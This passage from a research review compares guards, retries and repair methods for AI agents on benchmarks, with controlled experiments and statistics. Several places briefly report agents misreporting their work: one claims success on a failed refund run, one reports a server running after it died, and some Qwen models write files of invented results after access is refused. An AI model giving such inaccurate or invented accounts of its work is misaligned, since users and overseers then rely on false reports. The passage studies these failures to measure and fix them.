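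With the guards, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without them (19.9%) and failed two of the 429 it had passed (0.5%). Separating these results shows the harm to good runs, which is easy to miss in an average. By Vasudev and colleagues' condition for a net gain, guards with these rates would help any agent that fails more than about 2.3% of its tasks without them.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results. The guard that looks for skipped tools therefore uses the same model that wrote the list of required calls. Two people approved every scenario, and the judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The guards were also designed around failures on the same benchmark, and nobody tested them on another.

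### Tests on tasks that played no part in the design

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested their guard on benchmarks other than the one they derived it from. Their agents diagnose failures in online applications made up of many small services that call one another. The agent searches logs and measurements, then names the service where the failure began.

The researchers coded 154 wrong diagnoses and found twelve failure modes in three families. In the first family, the agent never looks for decisive evidence, for instance because it doesn't compare the system with its state before the incident. In the second, it finds the evidence but misreads it, for example by taking missing data as a sign of health. In the third, its reasoning isn't tied to the evidence, as when it keeps its first theory despite contrary findings.

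They built DiagGuard from these families, and it has two parts. The Grounder gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query. The Verifier provides a list of checks to make before the agent starts work, and prompts it to compare its answer with the evidence before it finishes. Both work through prompts and tools, so the agent can ignore them.

They kept the rules fixed and tested them on two other benchmarks, with six agent frameworks and two models. One of the models (Doubao) and five of the frameworks had supplied none of the coded failures. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Twelve combinations used only 57 incidents each, so the smallest gain amounts to two incidents. But if DiagGuard had no effect and each result was as likely to rise as fall, the chance of 14 improvements would be about 1 in 16,000.

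On the other benchmark, which has 400 incidents, they ran each version five times with Doubao:

| Guard | Correct diagnosis in one attempt | Correct in at least one of three | Cost per incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.5% | 56.9% | $0.09 |
| Verifier | 47.6% | 61.3% | $0.17 |
| Grounder | 48.0% | 62.0% | $0.10 |
| Both | 52.5% | 67.1% | $0.16 |

The Grounder gives half the benefit for about one cent. The Verifier alone costs slightly more than the Grounder and Verifier together and helps less, which suggests that agents don't do better simply because they spend more. Three unguarded attempts contain a correct diagnosis more often than one guarded attempt does, but they cost about $0.27, and someone has to recognise which diagnosis is right.

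With DiagGuard, the average number of failure modes per run also fell from 1.94 to 1.39, and seven of the eleven modes that Lu and colleagues could compare became significantly rarer. Agents gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 4.7% of runs, down from 15.1%, but they did not misinterpret measurements less often (11.8% before and 13.6% after). So DiagGuard seems to get agents to look at more evidence without making them much better at interpreting it. Lu and colleagues report only net changes in accuracy, so it is unclear how many correct diagnoses the guard turned into wrong ones.

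Luo, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBank*, also used separate test tasks, but had a language model make the repairs. Claude Opus 4.8 read failed runs by a fixed model, Qwen3.6-27B, and proposed changes to its harness. The software first tried each change on a sample of training tasks. It rejected changes whose new code never ran, and changes whose benefit could easily have been chance. For this second test, it calculated

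z = Δ / (σ / √n)

where Δ is the average improvement per task, σ is the standard deviation of those improvements and *n* is the number of tasks. A change needed a z of at least 1.96, the usual 5% threshold.

Luo and colleagues then tested the old harness and the chosen one on tasks not used in the search, with three attempts per task for each. On six benchmarks, the success rate rose by between 9.2 and 15.4 points, and all six gains passed the threshold. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, it rose by 5.1 points, but with only 26 test tasks z was 0.78, so they call that result preliminary.

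Some of the changes resemble the guards described earlier. The model often used up its whole reasoning allowance and returned an empty reply, so one change turns off extended reasoning, but only after this has happened. On LiveCode, a set of programming problems, neither a reasoning allowance 16 times as large nor turning reasoning off throughout gave the same benefit, so it mattered when reasoning was turned off. Another change makes the agent check its work before it finishes.

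### Fixes that suit one model

In the same research, Luo and colleagues found that a fix that helps one model may barely help another. On AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, Qwen3.6-27B mostly failed by returning empty turns, and a check before finishing helped. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters made careless errors, and a checklist before submission helped. When the researchers swapped the two fixes, the models gained only 0.2 and 1.2 points. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which also made careless errors, gained 13.5 points from the checklist. It gained 5.8 points from the check before finishing, probably because the two fixes overlap.

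On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, both Qwen models tended to reason for too long. A fix found for the smaller model raised its score by 11.7 points and the larger model's by 11.0. The same fix never triggered on Gemini, which reasoned too little. A change that made Gemini reason more raised its score by 15.3 points, but adding that change to the larger Qwen model's improved harness lowered that model's score by 15.7.

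The diagnosis can also be wrong. On AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 attributed a group of failures to missing knowledge, when the model lacked the ability to do the tasks. With the added knowledge, the model still had no successes in 24 attempts, so the software rejected the change. Without a test of each repair, the added text would have stayed in the harness and taken up space in the context without improving results.

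Studies disagree on whether failures come from the model or from the framework it runs in. Naik and colleagues found that each model failed in much the same way in three frameworks. They conclude that stronger models tend to leave calls out while weaker ones choose or repeat the wrong calls. However, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weakest models they tested, had 55% missing calls, almost as many as GPT-5.2 Pro. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that two different models failed more alike in the same framework than one would expect from runs in different frameworks.

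The frameworks may explain much of this disagreement. Naik and colleagues gave the agents the same instructions and tools in all three frameworks and let the model choose the calls. Some of Lu and colleagues' frameworks prescribe a fixed plan or split the work among several agents, which leaves less room for models to behave differently. Even so, two models failed differently in one of the looser frameworks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up a cause outside the permitted set in 82% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 20% for Qwen. A team that changes its model or harness has good reason to count failures again before keeping its old guards.

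### Diagnosis followed by another run

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes in the next run after the first one fails. It divides the failed trajectory into steps and links those that share data, such as an order number or an error message. Two statistical detectors mark unusual steps. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the marked parts, names a likely cause and writes advice, which the harness adds to the start of the next run. The software allows up to three re-runs and records which problems the earlier ones fixed.

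Many agents soon stop following advice given at the start of a run. In 173 re-runs, 99% of agents followed the advice immediately after receiving it, 71% were still following it by the fifth tool call, and fewer than half were by the thirteenth. AgentTether therefore also checks for repeated calls, departures from the advice and forgotten corrections, and adds reminders during the run.

Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-max on 261 τ-bench tasks in retail, air travel and banking. It failed 123, and only those went on to the next stage. The table shows how many of these the agent solved within three re-runs.

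| Help before each re-run | Failed tasks later solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| The evaluator's verdict on the failed run | 39.0% |
| The agent's own reflection on its failure | 44.7% |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and advice | 60.2% |
| The same, with reminders during the run | 69.1% |

The comparison with unaided retries is a major strength. It shows that the agent's own reflection added almost nothing, and that the verdict of an evaluator with the right answers didn't help by itself, but that the diagnosis did. The diagnosis also helped GPT-5.4 on the banking tasks, where the full system solved 65.1% of the failed tasks, compared with 17.4% for blind retries.

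It's less clear why the diagnosis works. The detector trained on successful runs from other benchmarks appears to matter, since removing it lowered the repair rate to 46.3%. But on banking failures, the step the system ranked most suspicious was a median of 5.5 steps from the first visible error, compared with 6.0 when assuming the error lay near the end. The advice may work partly because another model reviews the run, even when it doesn't find the exact step.

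The reminders also did some harm. The agents succeeded on 13 banking tasks only with reminders and on three only without them. They received an average of 11 reminders per task in the first group and 29 in the second, often about an action that the task required. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent kept changing its plan instead of carrying out the action.

AgentTether also depends on someone noticing that the run has failed. In these tests, the benchmark's evaluator detected the failures and supplied evidence for the diagnosis. The bookshop agent confidently reported success at the end of its failed run, which would not have triggered a re-run. Re-runs also work better in a benchmark, which can restore its database, than in a shop that has already emailed the customer.

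### What the comparisons leave out

No two studies measured gains in the same way, so ranking the guards by their gains would be misleading. The table compares the test designs.

| Guard | What the researchers measured | Relation of the guard to the test tasks | Added cost | Effect on runs that would have succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Forbidden actions stopped | Hand-written rules came from the tested risks; o1's rules faced mostly new cases | Under 3 milliseconds per check | Success on safe household tasks fell by 4.4 points |
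| Agent-C | Conformance and tasks completed within the policy | Rules encode the policy used in the tests | New attempts at rejected calls | Included in the net rise in completed tasks |
| GuardianAgentBench guards | Correct answers and tool calls | Drawn from failures on the same benchmark | Three model calls before each tool step | 2 of 429 lost |
| DiagGuard | Correct service named | Tested on two other benchmarks | From $0.09 to $0.16 per incident | Only net change known |
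| HarnessBank | Tasks solved | Separate test tasks from the same benchmarks | Many trial runs to find each change | Only net change known |
| AgentTether | Failed tasks later solved | Advice comes from an earlier run of the same task | 13% fewer tokens than blind retries | Unmeasured, because successful tasks were not re-run |

A guard's overhead depends mostly on whether it needs another language model. AgentSpec's checks take negligible time compared with the coding agent's average run of 25 seconds, unless a rule requires a decision from a person or a model. The guards on tool calls need three answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 before every step, and Naik and colleagues don't report the added time or money. AgentTether uses fewer tokens than blind retries because its agents take fewer steps, but far more than stopping after the first run.

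### Gains that may be chance

Only AgentTether's tests include a comparison group that simply retries the whole task. Qwen3.7-max solved 138 of the 261 tasks at first and 223 after AgentTether's help. Blind retries produced 53 additional successes, so AgentTether's 85 can't all be credited to its repairs. Re-running only the failed tasks also biases the result upward, since no success can turn into a failure.

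Running every task in both conditions removes this bias. If a guard has no effect, about as many tasks should move from failure to success as from success to failure. In the test with Claude Opus 4.5, 30 tasks moved from failure to success and two moved the other way, which is very unlikely to be luck. But losing only two successes is odd, because agents usually vary more than this between runs. Either these scenarios give unusually stable results, or the guarded runs weren't fully independent of the earlier ones.

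Luck can also inflate results when researchers choose the best of several versions. Luo and colleagues give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier program that modifies its own harness. On LiveCode, it chose the best of 15 versions after one run on 15 tasks. That version solved 73% in that run but 53% in a second evaluation. When Luo and colleagues removed the significance test from their own method, 62% to 76% of later rounds appeared to bring progress even though the changes had no real effect.

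A guard can also give the agent more attempts within a single run. The guards on tool calls allow two revisions at each step, while the unguarded agent cannot revise its first choice. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. To measure that, Naik and colleagues would have needed a group of agents that had to reconsider the same calls without being told what was wrong.

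## Experiments that separate a guard's effect from a lucky retry

Suppose the bookshop agent tries to finish although no refund has gone through. A guard sends it back with a message about the failed payment, and this time the refund works. The message may have corrected the mistake, but another attempt might have succeeded by luck without it. Or the interruption might have made the agent check its work again, whatever the message said.

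Researchers can use two comparison groups to separate a guard's effect from a lucky retry. In a resampling control, the agent retries without a correction, which shows how often luck alone repairs a run. A sham guard interrupts at the same moments as the real one but adds only generic text, such as a request to review the work. Both guards give the agent the same extra turns, so a reliable difference between their results must come from the content of the text.

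Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 failed bookshop runs are each retried under three conditions, and that 30 succeed with no correction, 38 after the sham guard's message and 55 after the real one. A researcher who tested only the real guard would credit it with all 55 repairs. Luck accounts for 30 of them and the interruption for another eight, which leaves 17 for the content of the guard's message.

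### A server that stops with its session

Agarwal and Jain's server rule shows why a study needs both controls. One of their tasks is to build a small server that stores named values and lets other programs reach them over a network. An unguarded agent wrote the server, ran it inside its own command-line session, stored the number 42 and read it back. The agent then reported that the server had started and ended its work. The server shut down when the session ended, so the verifier had nothing to connect to.

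In an attempt with the guard, the agent made the same mistake. When it tried to stop, the guard sent its reminder to relaunch and test the server. The agent ran `setsid -f python3 server.py`, which starts a program in its own session, and repeated its test. All seven verifier tests passed.

This pair of runs makes the mechanism clear, but it doesn't show that the guard caused the success. In the same experiment, 4 of 12 unguarded attempts at server tasks passed, so some agents avoid the mistake on their own. An agent asked only to check its work might also have noticed the problem.

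### Five conditions on the same tasks

To separate these explanations, Agarwal and Jain ran Terra, the middle of three GPT-5.6 tiers, in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. They used 14 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 that their rules cover and 16 that the rules don't cover. Each task got two attempts in each of five conditions, 300 attempts in all:

- **No guard.**
- **Real guard:** their finished set of 11 rules, which act only in the risky states they describe.
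- **Sham guard:** generic review text of similar length, at the same events on the same tasks.
- **Always verify:** an instruction to verify the final product whenever the agent tries to stop, on every task.
- **Reconsider:** a general request to reconsider the solution, also on every task.

They fixed the tasks, the schedule and the code for every condition before the first attempt. They randomized the order of the conditions within each round of attempts.

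| Condition | Passed on covered tasks | Real guard's lead in points (95% interval) | p | Passed on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real guard | 17 of 28 | | | 21 of 32 |
| No guard | 11 of 28 | 21.4 (7.1 to 35.7) | 0.032 | 20 of 32 |
| Sham guard | 10 of 28 | 25.0 (7.1 to 46.4) | 0.061 | 19 of 32 |
| Always verify | 11 of 28 | 21.4 (7.1 to 39.3) | 0.064 | 16 of 32 |
| Reconsider | 12 of 28 | 17.9 (−3.6 to 42.9) | 0.280 | 18 of 32 |

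The comparison with the sham was chosen in advance as the main one. Its interval excludes zero, but its p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, because the two are calculated differently. For the interval, the software resamples the 14 tasks at random many times. For the p-value, it flips the sign of each task's difference at random and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Tasks with the same result in both conditions don't affect the p-value, so a low one is hard to reach in a small experiment. If only five tasks differ and all five favour the guard, 2 of the 32 possible sign patterns are as extreme as the real one, which gives p ≈ 0.06.

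The real text therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The sham interrupted 26 of 28 attempts on covered tasks and did slightly worse than no guard (−3.6 points, interval −17.9 to 10.7). Interruption alone is thus unlikely to explain most of the gain, although a smaller benefit from it would still fit the data.

The other 16 tasks give a rough idea of how much luck matters. No rule applies to them, so neither the real guard nor the sham should have intervened. Agents passed 21 times with the real guard, 19 times with the sham and 20 times with no guard. Agents that were always told to verify passed only 16 times. Four fewer passes than with no guard could be luck, but there's no sign that routine checking helped.

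The rules came from the same benchmark tasks, so the panel shows that their content mattered on tasks of that kind, but not that they would work on new ones. Agarwal and Jain founded the company that makes the guard software, so they have a financial interest in the result. They have published the code and the outcome of every attempt, so others can check the figures.

The sham also only adds an instruction where a real rule denies a command, because repeated generic denials could leave the agent stuck. On the damaged-database tasks, the agent passed all four attempts with the real guard and two with the sham. These two extra passes, out of the real guard's total lead of seven, may come from blocking the command rather than from the wording.

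In the second round, the provider's rate limits stopped many attempts before they had properly begun. Before running any repeats, Agarwal and Jain set a rule for replacing these attempts. In the unguarded condition, 25 of the 30 second-round results are originals, while in the other four conditions all of them are replacements. Comparing a guard with no guard therefore partly compares runs made at different times. Comparing a guard with the sham is more reliable, since nearly all second-round results for both came from the first set of repeats.

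### From interruption to success

Agarwal and Jain used ordinary software to search the command logs for the behaviour they had planned for each rule, such as relaunching the server and then testing it. The software treated every condition the same way. It couldn't classify four attempts in each condition because the evidence was in the finished files, not the commands.

| Condition | Risky state arose | Agent was interrupted | Intended behaviour followed | Passed |
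| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real guard | 26 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 22 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
| No guard | 25 of 28 | | 11 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Sham guard | 26 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 13 of 24 | 10 of 28 |
| Always verify | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Reconsider | 24 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 12 of 24 | 12 of 28 |

This is stronger evidence than the pass counts. Agents reached the risky state about equally often in every condition, but only the real text reliably led to the intended behaviour. Even if all four uncoded attempts had been counted against the guard, it would still lead 22 to at most 18.

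However, only 12 of the 22 attempts with the intended behaviour passed. On the server tasks, agents relaunched and tested the server correctly in all 12 guarded attempts. Seven of these passed, compared with four without a guard and three with the sham. On a task to rebuild a program from its compiled version, the agent made the required comparison in both guarded attempts but failed both because it still couldn't work out the missing part.

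The other five passes came from six attempts: the two in which the intended behaviour didn't follow and the four that the software couldn't code. So at least three of the real guard's 17 passes came from tasks where nobody measured whether the agent changed its behaviour as intended.

Agarwal and Jain also tested the server rule on the other two tiers, the cheaper Luna and the more expensive Sol. They used seven tasks with three attempts each, and ran the guarded and unguarded attempts on the same day. With the guard, Luna's passes rose from 11 to 19 of 21 and Sol's from 7 to 19. No task got worse on either tier. Five tasks improved for Sol (p = 0.063 by the calculation above) and four for Luna (p = 0.125). The effect is large, but the test had no sham, so it doesn't isolate what the text contributed.

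### The whole benchmark and its cost

A guard that helps on 14 selected tasks may matter little across a whole benchmark. Agarwal and Jain therefore ran each tier twice on 87 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with and without guards. (They couldn't install the agent in the other two.) Each tier had its own set of rules.

| Tier | Tasks on which a guard acted | pass@1 | Change in points (95% interval) | p | pass@2 | pass^2 | Change in cost |
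| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luna | 12 | 59.8% → 63.2% | +3.4 (−3.4 to 10.3) | 0.43 | 69.0% → 72.4% | 50.6% → 54.0% | −5.2% |
| Terra | 15 | 64.4% → 70.7% | +6.3 (−1.7 to 14.4) | 0.17 | 73.6% → 80.5% | 55.2% → 60.9% | +0.9% |
| Sol | 81 | 75.3% → 80.5% | +5.2 (0.0 to 10.9) | 0.09 | 86.2% → 87.4% | 64.4% → 73.6% | +47.7% |

None of the changes in average success is statistically conclusive. The most striking result is Sol's gain in pass^2, which follows from these task counts:

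| Attempts passed | Tasks without guards | Tasks with guards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 12 | 11 |
| One | 19 | 12 |
| Both | 56 | 64 |

Without guards, pass@2 = (19 + 56) / 87 = 86.2% and pass^2 = 56 / 87 = 64.4%. With guards, pass@2 = (12 + 64) / 87 = 87.4% and pass^2 = 64 / 87 = 73.6%. The number of tasks Sol solved at least once rose only from 75 to 76, while the number it solved both times rose from 56 to 64. We would expect this pattern if guards make an agent more reliable but not more capable.

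Some of the movement would also have happened by chance. Nine tasks moved into the bottom row with guards and one moved out. If the guards had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But this is one of several measures across three tiers, and the splits in the other two tiers were more even (13 to 8 for Terra, 9 to 6 for Luna).

Sol's result is also the weakest evidence of why the guards helped. Its broad rules cover themes such as the task's requirements and scope, and they acted on 81 of the 87 tasks. The benchmark runs had no sham, so extra turns may account for part of the improvement. The panel's finding of no benefit from general checking applies only to Terra. The guarded and unguarded runs also took place on different dates, so a change in the provider's service could have affected them differently.

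With the broad rules, Sol's total cost rose from $111.38 to $164.50, and it passed nine more of its 174 attempts. Each additional pass therefore cost $5.90, compared with an average of $0.85 per pass without guards. Terra's narrower rules brought 11 additional passes for only 42 cents, but its average time per attempt doubled from 176 to 355 seconds. Slower service on the day of the guarded runs may explain part of this increase, since the guard increased the average by only 13% in the panel.

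On the 14 tasks that Terra's rules cover, guarded Terra passed 20 of 28 attempts for $7.19, and unguarded Sol passed 18 for $14.48. Agarwal and Jain present this as a way to match a stronger model at half the price. But they chose these tasks because Terra's rules apply to them, and the 7.1-point difference in pass rate has an interval from −21.4 to 35.7 points. Terra's gain on these tasks, from 10 passes to 20, is also larger than the panel's gain with the same rules, from 11 to 17.

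### Rolling back and naming the failed check

In Dubey's trial, when a check on totals or required calls detects a wrong answer, the software begins the repair by restoring the conversation to the last step at which the agent gathered facts. The model then continues from there. All versions of the repair start from the same restored history, so they differ only in the text the software adds.

Dubey tried this on 55 failed runs and repeated each version three times. The first row below is the resampling control.

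| Text added after the rollback | Runs recovered | p against rollback alone | Model calls per recovered run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | | 14.7 |
| Which check failed, without any values | 45% | 0.0005 | 6.4 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 | 5.8 |
| What the check found, with the values | 36% | 0.019 | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 | 7.2 |
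| An adaptive choice of repair | 21% | 0.61 | 10.6 |

Three of the five versions have a p-value below 0.05, but running five tests raises the chance of a false positive. If no version had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. Only the message that names the failed check has a p-value below 0.01.

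The general instruction works much like a sham guard, since it arrives at the same moment and doesn't identify the mistake. It recovered about 20 runs, compared with 25 for the message that named the check. Dubey doesn't report testing whether the two differ, and a difference of about five runs could easily be luck. So the trial shows that naming the check beats a plain retry, but not that it beats a general request to look again.

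General requests may also work better on these tasks than they did in the Terra panel. The small models here mostly made arithmetic mistakes, which an agent can find by redoing the calculation. But the agent with the dying server had already tested it and got the right answer, so repeating the test in the same session would have suggested again that the server worked.

Supplying the values didn't help more than naming the check, although 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. The successful message therefore probably didn't work by giving away the answer. The result also shows that these models can fail to use a correct answer already in their context.

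Over 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The checks never flagged a good run, so none were ruined, but the trial also didn't test what a false alarm would do. The counts match those of the first set of runs described earlier, which Dubey used to write the checks. On new tasks, the checks may miss more failures or interrupt some good runs.

The cause of a failure also limits what a retry can fix. In a separate test with 25 live runs and five types of planted failure, retries repaired four of the five goal-drift cases and none of the other failures. If a tool is broken, the agent gets the same bad result again. When the agent looped, the software helped by ending the run after 10 steps, whereas earlier runs had continued to 30.

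### Replaying the history before a repair

Restarting the whole task makes it harder to tell what a repair did. The new run may take a different path right from the first step and never reach the situation that caused the original failure. If it succeeds, the repair may not be the reason.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a program called SymTrace to keep the earlier history fixed. It works in three steps:

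1. **Record.** During the original run, SymTrace saves every request to a model or tool, together with the reply and its place in the sequence.
2. **Replay.** It restarts the agents, but answers their requests with the saved replies. Before each reply, it checks that the request matches the original and ends the replay if it doesn't.
3. **Intervene.** At a chosen step, it adds the repair text and lets the model and tools respond live again.

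In the bookshop run, SymTrace could return the same order details and payment error, then add a correction just before the agent writes its email. Because the earlier steps are identical, any difference in results between two versions of the correction would come from their text or from chance after that point.

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. The original failure returned in 68.0% of attempts when they restarted the task from the beginning and in 80.8% when they replayed the history up to the failure, as judged by a language model. In 71% of cases, the history had only two or three recorded steps to reuse. The difference between replaying and restarting was 12.8 points overall, but 25.7 points in cases with at least nine steps to reuse.

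Replay doesn't control what happens after the chosen step. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request but rejected the one made during the replay because it had received too many requests. Saved replies also can't recreate changes in the outside world. If the original agent created an order and SymTrace only replays the confirmation, a later live step may look for an order that doesn't exist.

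A full re-run can also fail where the original run succeeded. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat.

Some apparent repairs also leave the original problem in place. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. The agents couldn't get the weather data from the web pages. In a re-run, they answered 30% from general historical patterns, and the verifier accepted it because the number was right. Under a resampling control, this would count as a lucky success, but a researcher who had added a correction to the same run might have counted it as a repair.

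The study then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. Its method, SymTrace, uses fixed rules to look for four symptoms, such as repeated steps or an ignored error, and a language model confirms or rejects each one. SymTrace then replays the run up to the first suspicious step and adds a message that names the symptom and the evidence.

| Repair | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
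| Generic text at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Generic text at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| New run with general criticism | 3 | 3.7% |
| New run after self-reflection | 3 | 4.3% |
| New run with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Specific text at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

The specific repair beat every alternative in all three frameworks, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The first two rows resemble sham guards because they use generic text, but that text appears at different steps from the specific text. Luan and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the choice of step or the wording made the difference. Testing generic text at the suspicious step would have separated the two effects.

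The re-runs may also be a weak comparison. The 536 failures required at least 1,534 unguided attempts, but the study counted only 1,021 calls, fewer than one per attempt. Either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended almost immediately. The prompt asked only for the final answer and a short note about what evidence would be needed, which may have encouraged agents to answer without visiting any websites. The specific repair made more calls (1,328), although a reader would expect fewer from the limit on attempts.

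In the tests of AgentTether described earlier, blind retries repaired 43.1% of failures within three re-runs, compared with 6.9% here. How often a retry succeeds by luck depends on the model, the tasks and how the retry works, so each study needs to run its own resampling control.

### How the delivery of a message changes the response

A real guard and a sham should also deliver their text the same way. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the guidance constant and changing where it appeared in the conversation.

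Their tools returned three kinds of error. The agent was supposed to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call using the error message after a correctable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one, such as a refusal of access.

To exclude luck, the experiments used software that always produces the same output for the same input. Two versions of a conversation share the same history up to the error, so a different next action has to come from the change in delivery. But the results don't show how agents behave at the higher temperatures common in practice.

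In their first study, they either left the error in the tool's reply or removed the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's message. They tested each version with and without a sentence of guidance. The table shows how often three of the models responded correctly. Each percentage is based on 60 conversations.

| Model and error | Tool's reply | Tool's reply with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
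| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, temporary | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B almost never followed the advice to retry when it was in the tool's reply, but always did when it was in the note. A researcher who had tested the advice only in the tool's reply might have concluded that it was useless. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same advice worked in either place.

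Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem and kept calling tools after permanent errors. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when explicitly told not to call any tool again. When Woo and colleagues instead changed the structure of the conversation by putting the message in a new user turn after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

A second study compared this new turn, with the failed call still in the history, to the note that replaced the call. The new turn produced more correct responses, by 3.9 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones, but the difference was about zero without two Llama models. For Llama-3.3-70B, removing the failed call reduced correct stopping from 95% to 2%, while the new turn raised it to 100%. Any guard that deletes the failed step from the conversation risks a similar drop, although this has shown up in only one model family.

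Woo and colleagues then built the new turn into software for running models and tested it on complete tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it raised the success rate on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. Their detection rules supplied the correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, and the wrong guidance for 3.9%. A version that received the exact type of each error scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the tool's reply rather than in a new turn. Identifying the error correctly may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

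A small test with a coding agent more closely resembled the bookshop failure. In 12 runs, a data service refused access. With the new turn, the agent reported the problem every time and never wrote a results file. Without it, one Qwen model reported the problem in four of six runs and wrote a file with invented results in two. Another Qwen model did each in three of six runs.

The advice to retry would be dangerous in the bookshop. If `refund` times out, the first call may already have sent the money, and a second could pay the customer twice. Woo and colleagues used only tools that read data in their first two studies and did not measure this kind of damage. They recommend limiting retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat. Before retrying a refund, the harness would have to check whether the first payment had gone through.

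## Whether the same failure returns on later attempts

A failure recurs when the same failure mode comes back after someone has seen and corrected it. Suppose a clerk tells the bookshop agent that it tried to refund €55 for a €40 atlas. The agent may propose the same refund again a few steps later. It may get the amount right that day but wrong when the same task comes up next week. Or it may refund a whole order when another customer returns only a damaged dictionary.

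The most direct measure of recurrence would be how often the failure happened again when it could have. Researchers rarely have that number, so they use substitutes.

| Where the failure returns | Measure | What the measure misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later in the same run | Exact repeat rate: the share of failed actions identical to one that had already failed in that run | The same mistake in a different call |
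| On a later attempt at the same task | Of the tasks repaired at the first new encounter, the share that the agent also solves at every later encounter up to the *k*-th (pass^k / pass^1) | Whether a new failure has the same cause as the old one |
| On a related task | The share of failures with a similar later failure, or the share of applicable checks that the agent violates | How often the agent avoided the failure, or whether it had the correction in its context |

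Early attempts to prevent recurrence relied on the model's own reflections. In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn and colleagues had an agent write down why an attempt failed and gave it that note for the next attempt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Agarwal and Jain's result is consistent with this, since a generic request to reconsider barely changed the pass rate. Newer methods mostly start from a failure that a tool, verifier or user has identified.

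### Repeats within a run

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add both the call and the error message to the context. The error message should make the model less likely to repeat the call, but the failed call itself may make repetition more likely, because language models tend to copy text from their context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured both effects in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

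The measure is the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes call *a* in context *C*, and *o* is the error message. G is positive if the record of the failure makes the call less likely. G was negative for all six models, averaging about −1 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of 2.8. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

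This test probably overstates the problem. Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones so that every model got the same items. Most were therefore calls the model was initially unlikely to write, whereas an agent's own failed call was likely from the start. In a second experiment, Gumaan addressed this by letting one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely on 24 simulated office tasks. The model had up to six steps per task and always chose the most likely token.

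| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, with a written ban on repeating failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
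| Kept both and blocked the failed call during generation | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

In the paired comparison, the written ban changed the exact repeat rate by −17 points, with an interval from −44 to +12, so it may have reduced repetition a lot or not at all. The averages in the table differ by only 7 points, probably because the paired comparison leaves out some tasks. Later in the paper, Gumaan writes that the ban increased repetition, which contradicts both figures. The ban raised the success rate by 17 points, or four more tasks out of 24, with an interval from 4 to 33 points. Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

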